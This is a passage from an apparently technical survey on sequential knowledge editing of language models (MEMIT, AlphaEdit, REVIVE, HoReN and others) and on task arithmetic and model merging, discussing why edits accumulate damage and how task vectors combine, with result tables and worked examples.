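Even results on the same dataset can contradict each other. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, MEMIT's efficacy was 96% in Gupta and colleagues' tests and 0.08% in Zhang and colleagues'. For AlphaEdit, *MEMOIR* (2025) reports 2% after only 7,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3, far below the 87% above. Differences this large probably come from implementation or settings. Singh found one such problem in EasyEdit, a toolkit for running these methods. With one option switched off, EasyEdit restores the original weights before returning, so any later test measures the unedited model.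 There is no evidence that this problem affected the other studies.

### Growing matrices

As edits accumulate, the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) grows. Gupta and colleagues measured this in Llama-3-8B over 10,000 edits. The norm rose with every batch of edits and ended at more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and about twice its original value with AlphaEdit, while matrices in unedited layers stayed the same.

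A larger matrix produces longer output vectors, and the final normalisation shrinks every other layer's contribution, just as it shrinks the prompt's contribution under strong steering. The other layers compute the same things as before, but their results have less influence on the logits.

Gupta and colleagues added up the lengths of all attention and MLP output vectors and calculated each layer's share of the total. The MLP in layer 8 contributed 1% before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. Together, the five layers that MEMIT edited contributed 85%. Gupta and colleagues argue that the edits succeed partly because the edited layers' outputs outweigh those of the rest of the network.

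Overconfident edits add to the problem. EMMET gave new facts an average probability of 0.99, MEMIT 0.77 and AlphaEdit 0.75, all much higher than for facts the model had learned in pretraining. Going from 0.77 to 0.99 raises the log-odds from 1.2 to 4.6, which requires a larger shift but doesn't change which answer the model prefers.

The remedy, ENCORE, adds to MEMIT the early stopping of gradient descent described in the previous section and a penalty on the squared norm of each weight change. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

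| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| With norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

The norm penalty helped most in preserving the edits but didn't improve fluency. Most of the fluency gain came from early stopping, so norm growth doesn't explain all of the damage.

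This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the method and performance improved. But the penalty shrinks all parts of the weight change, harmful or not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a large norm from that of a large change. Results from other methods fit the explanation less well. Adding the same kind of penalty to EMMET didn't appreciably improve general abilities, and it lowered editing scores. AlphaEdit already has such a penalty, and the norm of its edited matrices only doubled, yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests the model's general abilities had collapsed after 8,000 edits.

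Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, measured growth by summing the absolute values of the entries. In GPT-2 XL, this sum rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, compared with at most 0.27% in ordinary fine-tuning. When they set some columns of the weight change to zero, the layer's outputs on prompts from other tasks moved back towards those of the unedited model. Removing columns shrinks the change but also alters its effect, so this test has the same weakness as the norm penalty. A cleaner test would be to shorten the edited layer's output to its original length, keeping its direction, and check whether the lost abilities return.

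Norm growth could also result from damage. If a damaged model needs larger shifts to learn the next facts, each change makes the next one larger. For example, if each batch needs a change of 1 plus a tenth of the total so far, the total reaches 16 after 10 batches, 57 after 20 and 443 after 40, instead of 10, 20 and 40. This feedback would produce slow forgetting followed by a rapid collapse.

### Damage to the strongest directions

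Zhang and colleagues put the damage in particular directions of the weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The dominant parts are those with large singular values σᵢ.

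Zhang and colleagues rebuilt MLP matrices in Llama-3-8B from only their largest singular components, which made up 5% of the sum of singular values. The model kept about 63% of its performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Some of these tests have only two possible answers, so guessing may account for part of that figure.

They then divided the parts into ten groups, each with a tenth of the sum, and added a random change that read from only one group's input directions. Every change had the same norm. Changes to the first two groups caused sharp losses, and changes to the last three had little or no effect.

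This experiment is causal because the researchers chose which directions to disturb, but equal changes in the weights need not disturb the output equally. For a change of norm ε, the typical disturbance is proportional to ε times the size of the input's components along the group's directions. If ordinary inputs are ten times larger along dominant directions, the output moves ten times as far. A second version disturbed output directions instead and showed similar trends. If it otherwise mirrored the first, every group received a disturbance of the same expected size, which makes it better evidence that the dominant directions themselves matter.

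To see whether real edits damage these directions, Zhang and colleagues applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability held in the early rounds, deteriorated quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The dominant part of the matrix drifted from its original form but did not change sharply until about round 15, too late to have started the collapse. These directions are so sensitive that the smaller drift before then could have started it, but the timing alone can't prove that it did.

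By round 20, the dominant singular vectors were nearly orthogonal to the originals. Norm growth can produce this measurement without destroying anything pretraining had built. Suppose a matrix is 10u₁v₁ᵀ and the edits add 12u₂v₂ᵀ, with u₂ and v₂ orthogonal to u₁ and v₁. The dominant input direction is now v₂, which has zero similarity to v₁, but the matrix still maps v₁ to 10u₁.

The proposed remedy, REVIVE, expresses each weight change in terms of the original singular vectors and deletes every term that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction. Researchers can add this step to any method that changes weights. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

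| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |

After 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone, the model's general abilities were close to zero. When REVIVE was added to the editing methods, models kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000 edits.

REVIVE also greatly reduced norm growth. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE and to 163 with it. The benefit could come from protecting dominant directions, from keeping the norm small, or from both. Deleting an equally large part of each change in randomly chosen directions would separate the two explanations.

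The growth in GPT-J was also uneven. MEMIT multiplied the norm by 199 but the sum of absolute values by only 5.7. A uniform increase would have multiplied both by the same factor, so a small fraction of the entries must have grown far more than the rest.

### Spreading the rows apart

Liu and colleagues describe the damage in terms of hyperspherical energy. They treat each row of a matrix as a point on a sphere, ignoring its length, and add up the inverse distances between all pairs of points, each raised to a fixed power. The energy is high when many rows point in similar directions. Over 5,000 edits with six methods, sharp changes in energy accompanied drops in performance.

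This evidence is only a correlation, but Liu and colleagues also prove that a change in energy implies a minimum change in the layer's outputs on existing keys. The proof assumes orthogonal keys and small changes, and the second assumption is doubtful for a matrix whose norm has grown tenfold. Stable energy also doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its knowledge, because rotating all the rows together changes the outputs but leaves the distances between rows, and therefore the energy, the same.

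Their remedy, SPHERE, weakens or removes the part of each weight change that lies along the matrix's principal input directions (the dominant vᵢ of its singular value decomposition), rather than controlling energy directly. This is close to the input half of REVIVE. Because two different theories led to nearly the same operation, SPHERE's success can't show which theory is right.

SPHERE worked much better on zsRE than on CounterFact. After 15,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it scored 90% on the edited zsRE questions, counting an edit as successful only if the right answer was the most likely one. On CounterFact it scored 53%, and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 18% to 5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues stopped at 5,000 edits because every method did worse than the unedited model when they made more.

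### How far the remedies reach

After 10,000 edits with ENCORE, the model's general abilities were close to those of the unedited model. The test used six tasks with 100 questions each, so the average score had a random error of about two percentage points, and a small loss could have gone unnoticed. ENCORE's neighbourhood score of 60 on Llama-3-8B is also about 30 points below what other studies report for the unedited model.

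Zhang and colleagues tested REVIVE at 20,000 CounterFact edits. Adding it to other editing methods raised efficacy by 75% and fluency by 53% on average. These gains are relative to methods that had mostly failed by that point, so the benefit was large, but the percentages don't measure how well the models still worked.

UltraEdit and a related method, RLEdit, rescale the vectors behind each edit using a running average and standard deviation over all edits so far. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed only this step from each method. Performance collapsed over 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, so these methods are not stable without the rescaling. They also found that later edits succeeded more often when made after the full earlier sequence than when the same edits were made on a fresh model, presumably because the running statistics were more accurate by then.

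Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the weight changes stay bounded and approach right angles to one another. One assumption is that the distribution of gradients drifts more and more slowly as editing continues. They check this by showing that their running estimates stabilise. This is weak evidence about the gradients themselves, because an average over all past edits stabilises almost automatically as each new batch carries less weight than the last.

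*UltraEdit* (2025) reports the largest edit count, with stable performance up to 2 million edits, but acknowledges that it did not evaluate the edited models' performance at that scale. Fang and colleagues found that the method had changed 58% of unrelated answers after 10,000 edits, so success on the edited facts would not be enough to show that a model is still useful after 2 million.

Yang and colleagues report 100,000 edits without loss of general abilities, and also tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their method fine-tunes one carefully chosen part of the model and cycles through all the facts. When new facts arrive, it adds them to the list and trains again on the whole list. This avoids the problem of sequential editing without solving it. That may be good enough for many uses, because even a long list of facts is tiny compared with the pretraining data.

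### Storing edits outside the weights

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. HoReN, from Fang and colleagues, stores a key and a value for each edit. When a prompt's activation points in nearly the same direction as a stored key, HoReN adds that key's value to one layer's output. If no key matches, the model runs as before.

After 50,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, HoReN still scored above 89% on edited questions, on paraphrases and on keeping unrelated answers unchanged. Its storage grows by about 4 million parameters per 1,000 edits, reaching roughly 200 million at 50,000 edits, or 2.5% of the model's size.

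The main difficulty is recognising when an edit applies. With GRACE, an earlier method of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B answered almost every edited question correctly but only about 5% of paraphrases. HoReN performed less well on WikiBigEdit, where supposedly unrelated questions share subjects or relations with the edits. Over 500 to 3,000 edits, it preserved 63% to 68% of the answers to those questions, compared with 17% to 27% for AlphaEdit.

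Many benchmarks barely test the decision whether to apply an edit. Singh built a similar method and tried every action it could take on 1,689 queries from three datasets. Leaving the model alone was never the only correct choice, because every question asked for an edited answer. A method that applied edits too readily would not score any lower on such a benchmark, but it could give wrong answers to users who asked about something else.

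### More realistic tests

In Chen and colleagues' medical tests, even a single edit usually failed to make the model answer the question correctly. AlphaEdit succeeded on 44% to 48% of questions in Llama-3.1-8B, although it exceeds 90% on standard benchmarks. Across 100 edits, it preserved general mathematics performance well but did more harm on separate medical questions, which were closer to the edited subject. Accuracy on those questions fell by 9.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 28.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had withstood MEMIT best.

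Editing a fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to name a new head of government, for example, its answer about the leader's spouse should change too. Singh tested such consequences with RippleEdits, restoring the weights after each ROME or AlphaEdit edit so that damage could not accumulate. The scores also reflect whether other facts about the same subject stayed intact.

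| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ROME | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| New fact supplied in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Supplying the fact in the prompt, which changes no weights, worked best in both models. The editing methods were already behind after one edit, so better control of accumulated damage would not close the gap.

Long answers are difficult too. Fang and colleagues made 500 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, each with an answer several sentences long. HoReN scored 0.40 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and a method designed for long answers scored 0.22. Both scores are far from reliable recall, even though HoReN handled 100 times as many edits with short answers.

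### Small changes or restored linearity

If edits were additive, the 5,000th edit would have the same effect as if it were the first. The remedies either achieve this only partly or avoid the need for it.

Early stopping and norm penalties make each edit smaller but leave the network's curvature unchanged, so they raise the limit on how many edits can accumulate without removing it. If the edits in every pair reinforce each other, n edits of size ε produce interference roughly proportional to n²ε², and halving the size of each edit allows twice as many before interference reaches the same level. If the pairs have random signs, interference grows as nε², and halving the size allows four times as many.

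Protecting dominant directions shrinks the change and also removes its effects where the network is most sensitive. Within the edited layer, REVIVE leaves the response to dominant input directions exactly as it was, however large the rest of the change becomes. But edits still spill over, because ordinary inputs also have components along other directions and the later layers are still nonlinear. With this remaining spillover, the neighbourhood score is 62 after 10,000 edits, compared with 90 before editing.

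Ma and colleagues' theory predicts that UltraEdit's weight changes are orthogonal to one another, but orthogonal changes can still interfere through the Hessian. They also found that early edits help later ones, so the effect of an edit depends on the edits before it.

HoReN applies at most one stored edit to each query, so it doesn't depend on how the effects of several edits combine. It can still fail by choosing the wrong edit or applying one where none belongs.

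A direct test of additivity would compute several batches of edits separately on the same unedited model, then apply them alone, in pairs and all together. The interference formula for two weight changes uses only the loss in each case. Interference would stay near zero as batches were added if a remedy made edits additive. If the remedy only kept the edits small, interference would be hard to detect in pairs but could become large across all the batches.

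## Adding and subtracting fine-tuned skills

Fact editing changes a few matrices to alter single answers. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model to teach it a whole skill, such as recognising traffic signs. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed treating such a change as a vector that researchers can store, add, subtract and rescale. If θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning on task t and θₜ for the weights afterwards, the task vector is

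τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

Adding n task vectors gives a model with the weights

θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₙτₙ

The numbers α₁ to αₙ are the scaling coefficients. With a single task vector, α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0.5 moves halfway there, and α = −1 moves the same distance in the opposite direction as α = 1, which should remove the skill. Most studies use one coefficient for all the vectors and choose it by trying several values on held-out examples.

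### What the arithmetic can do

Most of the experiments use CLIP, a family of models that classify an image by finding the written label that best matches it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eight datasets, including car models, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits, then subtracted each task vector from the original weights. The table shows average accuracy for ViT-L/14, the largest of their three CLIP models. ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, was the control.

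| Model | Target task | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of matching size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Trained to do worse on the target | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had little effect on the target task, so the direction of a task vector matters as well as its length. Subtraction also worked on text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

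"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" evaluates addition by dividing the combined model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on that task alone. This normalised accuracy averaged 98.9% for pairs of task vectors. With all eight vectors, the best model reached 91.2%.

Task vectors can also form analogies. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled examples, Ilharco and colleagues combined

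τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

where the last two vectors come from ordinary language modelling on unlabelled reviews. With T5-base, a text model, accuracy on Yelp was 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for a model fine-tuned only on Amazon sentiment and 93.4% for one fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews.

Vectors from different tasks were nearly orthogonal, and Ilharco and colleagues speculate that this is why they combine so well. But orthogonal changes can still interfere through the Hessian, so orthogonality alone can't explain why the vectors combine well.

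### Does fine-tuning stay in the linear range?

A natural explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network responds linearly:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·g(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, computed at θ₀ for input x. The tangent space is the set of models that the right-hand side can produce. The approximation becomes exact as a network's width goes to infinity. If the approximation held for real models, the combined effect of several task vectors would be the sum of their separate effects.

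Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP. They fine-tuned the models normally, then used the right-hand side of the formula, with the resulting task vectors, as the model. Calculating τ·g(x) takes about as much compute as one more forward pass and doesn't require storing the gradient. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear range, this linearised model would have been about as accurate as the real one. It was much less accurate at all three model sizes. For ViT-B/32, its average accuracy on single tasks was roughly 70%, judging from their figures, while the real fine-tuned models exceeded 90%.

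That result leaves open the possibility that the nonlinear part of the response matters for learning each skill but not for combining skills. So Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also added all eight task vectors in both the real network and the linearised one, and tuned the coefficient separately for each network. The last column of the table shows a third approach, which trains the linear model itself.

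| Model | Unedited | Real network | Linearised after fine-tuning | Linearised during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% | 88.5% |

With the same task vectors, the linear model achieved 38% of the real network's gain in ViT-B/32 and 52% in ViT-L/14. The rest of the gain depended on the network's nonlinear response, so task arithmetic works in networks that do not behave linearly.

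The linearised models nevertheless combined task vectors better. Their normalised accuracy was higher (81.9% against 76.5% in ViT-B/32), and subtracting a task vector reduced accuracy on the target task to 14.8%, compared with 24.0% in the real network. Linearity evidently helps task vectors combine, but it isn't required.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that task arithmetic instead requires weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. For tasks that share no inputs, the condition is

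- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if x belongs to task i
- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks

This condition is stricter than additivity, which allows side effects on other tasks. But it doesn't require proportionality, so doubling αᵢ may have any effect on task i.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity* reports a weaker regularity.

The 2024 paper found that adding two task vectors to a model gives activations in its later layers that are close to the sum of those each vector produces alone. The paper does not explain why this approximate additivity should result in a model that is good at both tasks.

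For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a model is from the ideal with the disentanglement error

ξ(α₁, α₂) = E₁[d(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))] + E₂[d(f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over inputs from task 1 and task 2, and d is 1 if the two models predict different labels and 0 if they agree, so the error can be at most 2. If adding the second vector changes 5% of the labels on task 1, and adding the first changes 12% of those on task 2, the error is 0.17.

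The error counts all changed labels, including those that go from wrong to right, but misses changes in the logits that don't alter the top label. It also doesn't cover inputs from outside both tasks. A low error doesn't mean the model is accurate, since a task vector that changes nothing would score zero.

### A linear model that fails and a nonlinear one that works

Take a model with two weights, both zero at first, whose output for an input with features (a, b) is θ₁a + θ₂b. Inputs from task A have features (1, 0) and need an output of 1. Inputs from task B have features (1, 1) and need an output of −1. Gradient descent on each task alone gives

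τ_A = (1, 0) and τ_B = (−½, −½)

Each vector solves its own task perfectly. Their sum is (½, −½), which gives an output of ½ on task A and 0 on task B. The model is exactly linear in its weights, but performance drops on both tasks because they share the first feature, so each vector has a side effect on the other's task. Papers on task arithmetic usually call this interference. There is no interference in the stricter sense, because the separate effects predict the joint effect exactly.

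Suppose the output is instead a·tanh(θ₁) + b·tanh(θ₂), and task B's inputs have features (0, 1). Doubling τ_A far less than doubles the output on task A, because tanh flattens out. But τ_B changes only θ₂, which has no effect on task A. The disentanglement error is zero at every pair of coefficients.

Adding fine-tuned skills can also fail in real networks that are linear in their weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with ViT-B/32 models that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. When they trained linearised versions, accuracy averaged 27.8% on single tasks but fell to 3.8% after they added the eight vectors, below the untrained model's 5.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.5% on single tasks and 5.5% after addition. The separation between tasks therefore seems to come from pretraining.

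The pretrained network's gradients showed signs of this separation between tasks. A linearised model builds its predictions from a fixed set of functions, which its gradients determine. When the model was trained on satellite images, the functions it used were much stronger on those images than on photographs of cars. In a randomly initialised network, the functions used were much less concentrated on the training task.

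Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, object that weight disentanglement describes successful task arithmetic without explaining its cause. They suggest that a pretrained model uses different internal features for different tasks, and prove that this is sufficient for weight disentanglement if the linear approximation holds. Using separate features is a strict condition, and they acknowledge that real tasks often share features, as tasks A and B do in the first example.

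### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

Expanding the output on an input from task 1 shows what linearising a model removes. To second order, adding α₂τ₂ to a model that already contains α₁τ₁ changes the output by

α₂ g·τ₂ + ½α₂² τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + α₁α₂ τ₁ᵀHτ₂

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the output with respect to the weights. The first two terms are side effects of τ₂, and the third is interference. A linear model has no H, so only the first term remains. That term is small if pretraining has given the tasks largely separate gradients.

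Linearising a model after fine-tuning removes the other two terms but also loses much of each skill, because ordinary fine-tuning relied on the curvature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore trained the linearised model directly, so that the task vectors would work without curvature. Linearised training beat ordinary task arithmetic by 3.4 to 5.8 points across all model sizes (last column of the earlier table). It also improved subtraction, reducing target accuracy to 10.9% in ViT-B/32 and 7.9% in ViT-L/14, compared with 24.0% and 18.0% for ordinary task vectors.

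Linearised fine-tuning loses some accuracy on each separate task. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that imply a loss of about three points in ViT-B/32 and one point in ViT-L/14. This loss can outweigh the benefit of linearising. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested a model that had learned only a fixed set of ImageNet labels. Adding its task vectors gave 54.9% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning but only 41.8% after linearised fine-tuning, because the linearised model learned the single tasks less well.

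Linearised models also take two to three times as long to run as ordinary networks, and about twice as much memory to train. Larger models gain less from linearisation, probably because each weight has to change less during fine-tuning, which keeps them closer to linear even without it.

### How far task vectors can be scaled

The second-order terms in the expansion above grow with the square of the coefficients, so the error should be low near the pretrained weights and rise faster further out. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the disentanglement error for pairs of CLIP task vectors at coefficients from −3 to 3. They found that it was very low in a region around the pretrained weights and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1. The low-error region was larger in bigger models and in linearised ones.

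Adding task vectors in pairs gives too optimistic a picture of how well larger sums work. Eight vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other, together move the weights √8, or about 2.8, times as far as one does, and they form 28 pairs that can interfere. Porrello and colleagues compared sums of eight CLIP task vectors at a coefficient of 1 and at the best coefficient.

| Method | Coefficient | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
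|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 48.4% | 55.4% | 65.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 32.0% | 27.4% | 45.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Best | 73.5% | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 1 | 76.7% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | Best | 78.8% | 82.0% | 88.0% |

Adding eight ordinary task vectors at full strength made every model worse than it was before editing, although each vector alone produces a model that performs very well on its own task. With linearised models, the coefficient hardly had to be reduced. This is strong evidence that curvature causes the collapse, though ordinary and linearised fine-tuning also produce different task vectors, which may differ in length.

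The length of the vectors probably matters in ordinary fine-tuning as well. Ilharco and colleagues found that as the learning rate rose, accuracy fell faster for combined models than for single ones. They also found that task vectors settled quickly into their final direction, and that adding vectors taken after a few hundred training steps worked about as well as adding the final ones.

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, offers a related explanation by treating task vectors as approximate gradients. Suppose fine-tuning consists of a single step of gradient descent with learning rate η on the loss Lₜ. Then τₜ = −η∇Lₜ(θ₀), and the sum of the task vectors is

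−η∇(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)(θ₀)

After one training step from shared weights, the sum of the specialists' weight changes is exactly the step that joint training on all the tasks would take. After more steps, each specialist's gradients come from different weights, so the sum gradually stops matching joint training. On this account, task arithmetic could work without disentanglement, as long as one step of joint training is useful.

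### Training vectors to leave other tasks alone

Linearised fine-tuning leaves the first-order side effect α₂g·τ₂ in place. Porrello and colleagues reduce it with a method called TAK, which adds a penalty during fine-tuning. In a linearised model, adding τ₂ changes the outputs on an input x from task 1 by α₂J(x)τ₂, where J(x) is the matrix of slopes of all the outputs with respect to all the weights. The average squared change over task 1's data is

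α₂² τ₂ᵀG₁τ₂, where G₁ is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

This resembles MEMIT's preservation term but covers the whole network instead of one layer. Because G₁ summarises task 1's data, whoever trains τ₂ needs only the matrix, not the data. The full matrix would have a row and a column for every weight, so TAK approximates it layer by layer using pairs of much smaller matrices. Computing these for all eight tasks took about four minutes.

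Porrello and colleagues call this curvature regularisation because G₁ is the Hessian of a squared-error loss in the linearised model. The penalty reduces a first-order effect, whereas linearising the model removes the curvature of the outputs.

Adding eight TAK vectors together with a coefficient of 1 gave accuracies of 85.8% in ViT-B/32, 88.3% in ViT-B/16 and 91.6% in ViT-L/14. Tuning the coefficient added at most 0.2 points. Eight separately fine-tuned models averaged 90.9%, 92.4% and 93.8%, so the combined model trailed them by 2.2 to 5.1 points. Subtracting a TAK vector lowered accuracy on the target task to about 3.5%, compared with 7.5% to 9.3% for linearised fine-tuning alone.

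The benefit was less robust without linearisation. Porrello and colleagues applied the same penalty while fine-tuning only the attention layers of an ordinary ViT-B/32. The sum scored 83.1% at the best coefficient but 60.3% at a coefficient of 1. On six language tasks with T5-base, the combined TAK model reached 78.7%, compared with 75.7% for ordinary task vectors and 85.9% for separate models. Its normalised accuracy was 98.9%, which implies that the TAK specialists averaged only about 80%. Most of the remaining gap to the separate models therefore came from weaker specialists rather than from combining them.

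TAK's penalty also protects only the tasks whose matrices were available during fine-tuning, so it does not specifically prevent an existing vector from damaging a task added later.

Liu and colleagues' method, OrthoReg, needs no information about other tasks. For each layer's weight change ΔW, it adds the penalty

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

which pushes the columns of ΔW towards right angles to one another and towards length 1. Liu and colleagues argue that this also makes the vectors for different tasks more nearly orthogonal, and they observed smaller cosines between them. The table shows results for sums of eight vectors in two CLIP models.

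| Model | Method | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.3% | 77.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | With OrthoReg | 73.4% | 93.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.1% | 89.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | With OrthoReg | 88.2% | 100.1% |

Normalised accuracy can rise because the specialists get worse, so a value of 100% does not necessarily mean a near-total absence of interference, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret it. Dividing the first column by the second gives an average specialist accuracy of about 91% without OrthoReg and 78% with it for ViT-B/32, and about 94% and 88% for ViT-L/14. The combined models did improve, by 3 to 4 points, but much of the rise in normalised accuracy comes from weaker specialists.

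OrthoReg worked best when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention layers, reaching 80.9% in ViT-B/32 and 90.4% in ViT-L/14. Both scores are below TAK's on the same eight tasks. For subtraction, OrthoReg helped ordinary task vectors but barely helped linearised ones in these two models.

### How many task vectors a model can hold

In Ilharco and colleagues' tests, normalised accuracy fell from 98.9% for two task vectors to 91.2% for eight, with no sign of a sudden collapse. But they tuned the scaling coefficient for each combination, and a smaller coefficient can hide growing conflict between the vectors.

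The largest study of language models also reports smooth behaviour. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine subjects in mathematics, science and programming. They combined the specialists in 10,866 ways, using four methods, and measured the loss averaged over all nine subjects. For a model with N parameters and k task vectors, the average loss closely followed

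L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

L∞(N) is the level that the loss approaches as k grows, and b is a small constant. Adding vectors lowered the loss, and most of the improvement came from the first five or six. Any 1/k curve completes 80% of its fall from k = 1 by k = 5, so this pattern does not mark a threshold in the models.

Wang and colleagues derive the curve from a second-order expansion. They give each vector a coefficient of c/k, so the coefficients always add up to c. If the task vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ, their average has the same mean but covariance Σ/k. The expected loss is then

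L(θ₀) + c g·μ + ½c² μᵀHμ + c² tr(HΣ) / (2k)

where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian of the average loss, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term is damage from curvature, and it shrinks because averaging cancels the differences between vectors.

This makes merging look easier than adding skills at full strength. With nine vectors and c = 1, each vector is applied at a ninth of its original size. The measure also favours larger combinations, because a single specialist has to answer questions on eight subjects it never trained on. The average loss can therefore fall even if every skill is weaker than in its own specialist.

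The same expansion predicts what happens when each vector keeps a fixed coefficient α. The expected change in loss is

kα g·μ + ½α² (k² μᵀHμ + k tr(HΣ))

The benefit grows with k, but the part of the damage that comes from the shared direction μ grows with k². The best coefficient is

α = −g·μ / (k μᵀHμ + tr(HΣ))

For illustration, let g·μ = −1, μᵀHμ = 0.2 and tr(HΣ) = 0.8. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

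| Vectors | Change in loss at α = 1 | Best α | Change in loss at best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0.71 | −1.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.5 |
| 8 | +1.6 | 0.42 | −1.7 |
| 20 | +28 | 0.21 | −2.1 |

As researchers add vectors at a fixed coefficient, the sum first helps, then does nothing, then makes the model worse than before, much like the eight ordinary CLIP vectors at full strength. With a tuned coefficient, the loss keeps improving, but by smaller and smaller amounts. How sharp the decline looks therefore depends heavily on whether researchers reduce the coefficient as they add vectors.

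*Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) also predicts diminishing returns but attributes them to a limited effective parameter space that fills up as researchers add specialist models. Its analysis assumes LoRA's restricted weight changes, so the limit may differ for full fine-tuning.

Larger models can hold more skills. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, larger models had a lower final loss L∞ and generally a smaller A, so they needed fewer vectors to get close to that loss. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, reached a similar conclusion with Google's PaLM-2 models of 1 to 64 billion parameters. They fully fine-tuned specialists for eight kinds of language task and merged two, four, six or eight of them. Larger models kept more of their specialists' performance, especially in large merges, and so did models that had learned to follow instructions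 before the specialists were fine-tuned. The choice of merging method mattered little for the largest models.

Yadav and colleagues also tested the merged models on four kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on. Merging improved performance on these tasks, and merges of eight large specialists often beat a single model trained on all eight specialist tasks together. Perfect weight disentanglement would prevent this improvement, because task vectors would not change the output on unfamiliar tasks. The analogy between Amazon and Yelp reviews also depends on a vector affecting inputs outside its own task, so a method that removed every such effect would remove these benefits too.

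## Moving in a straight line between two models

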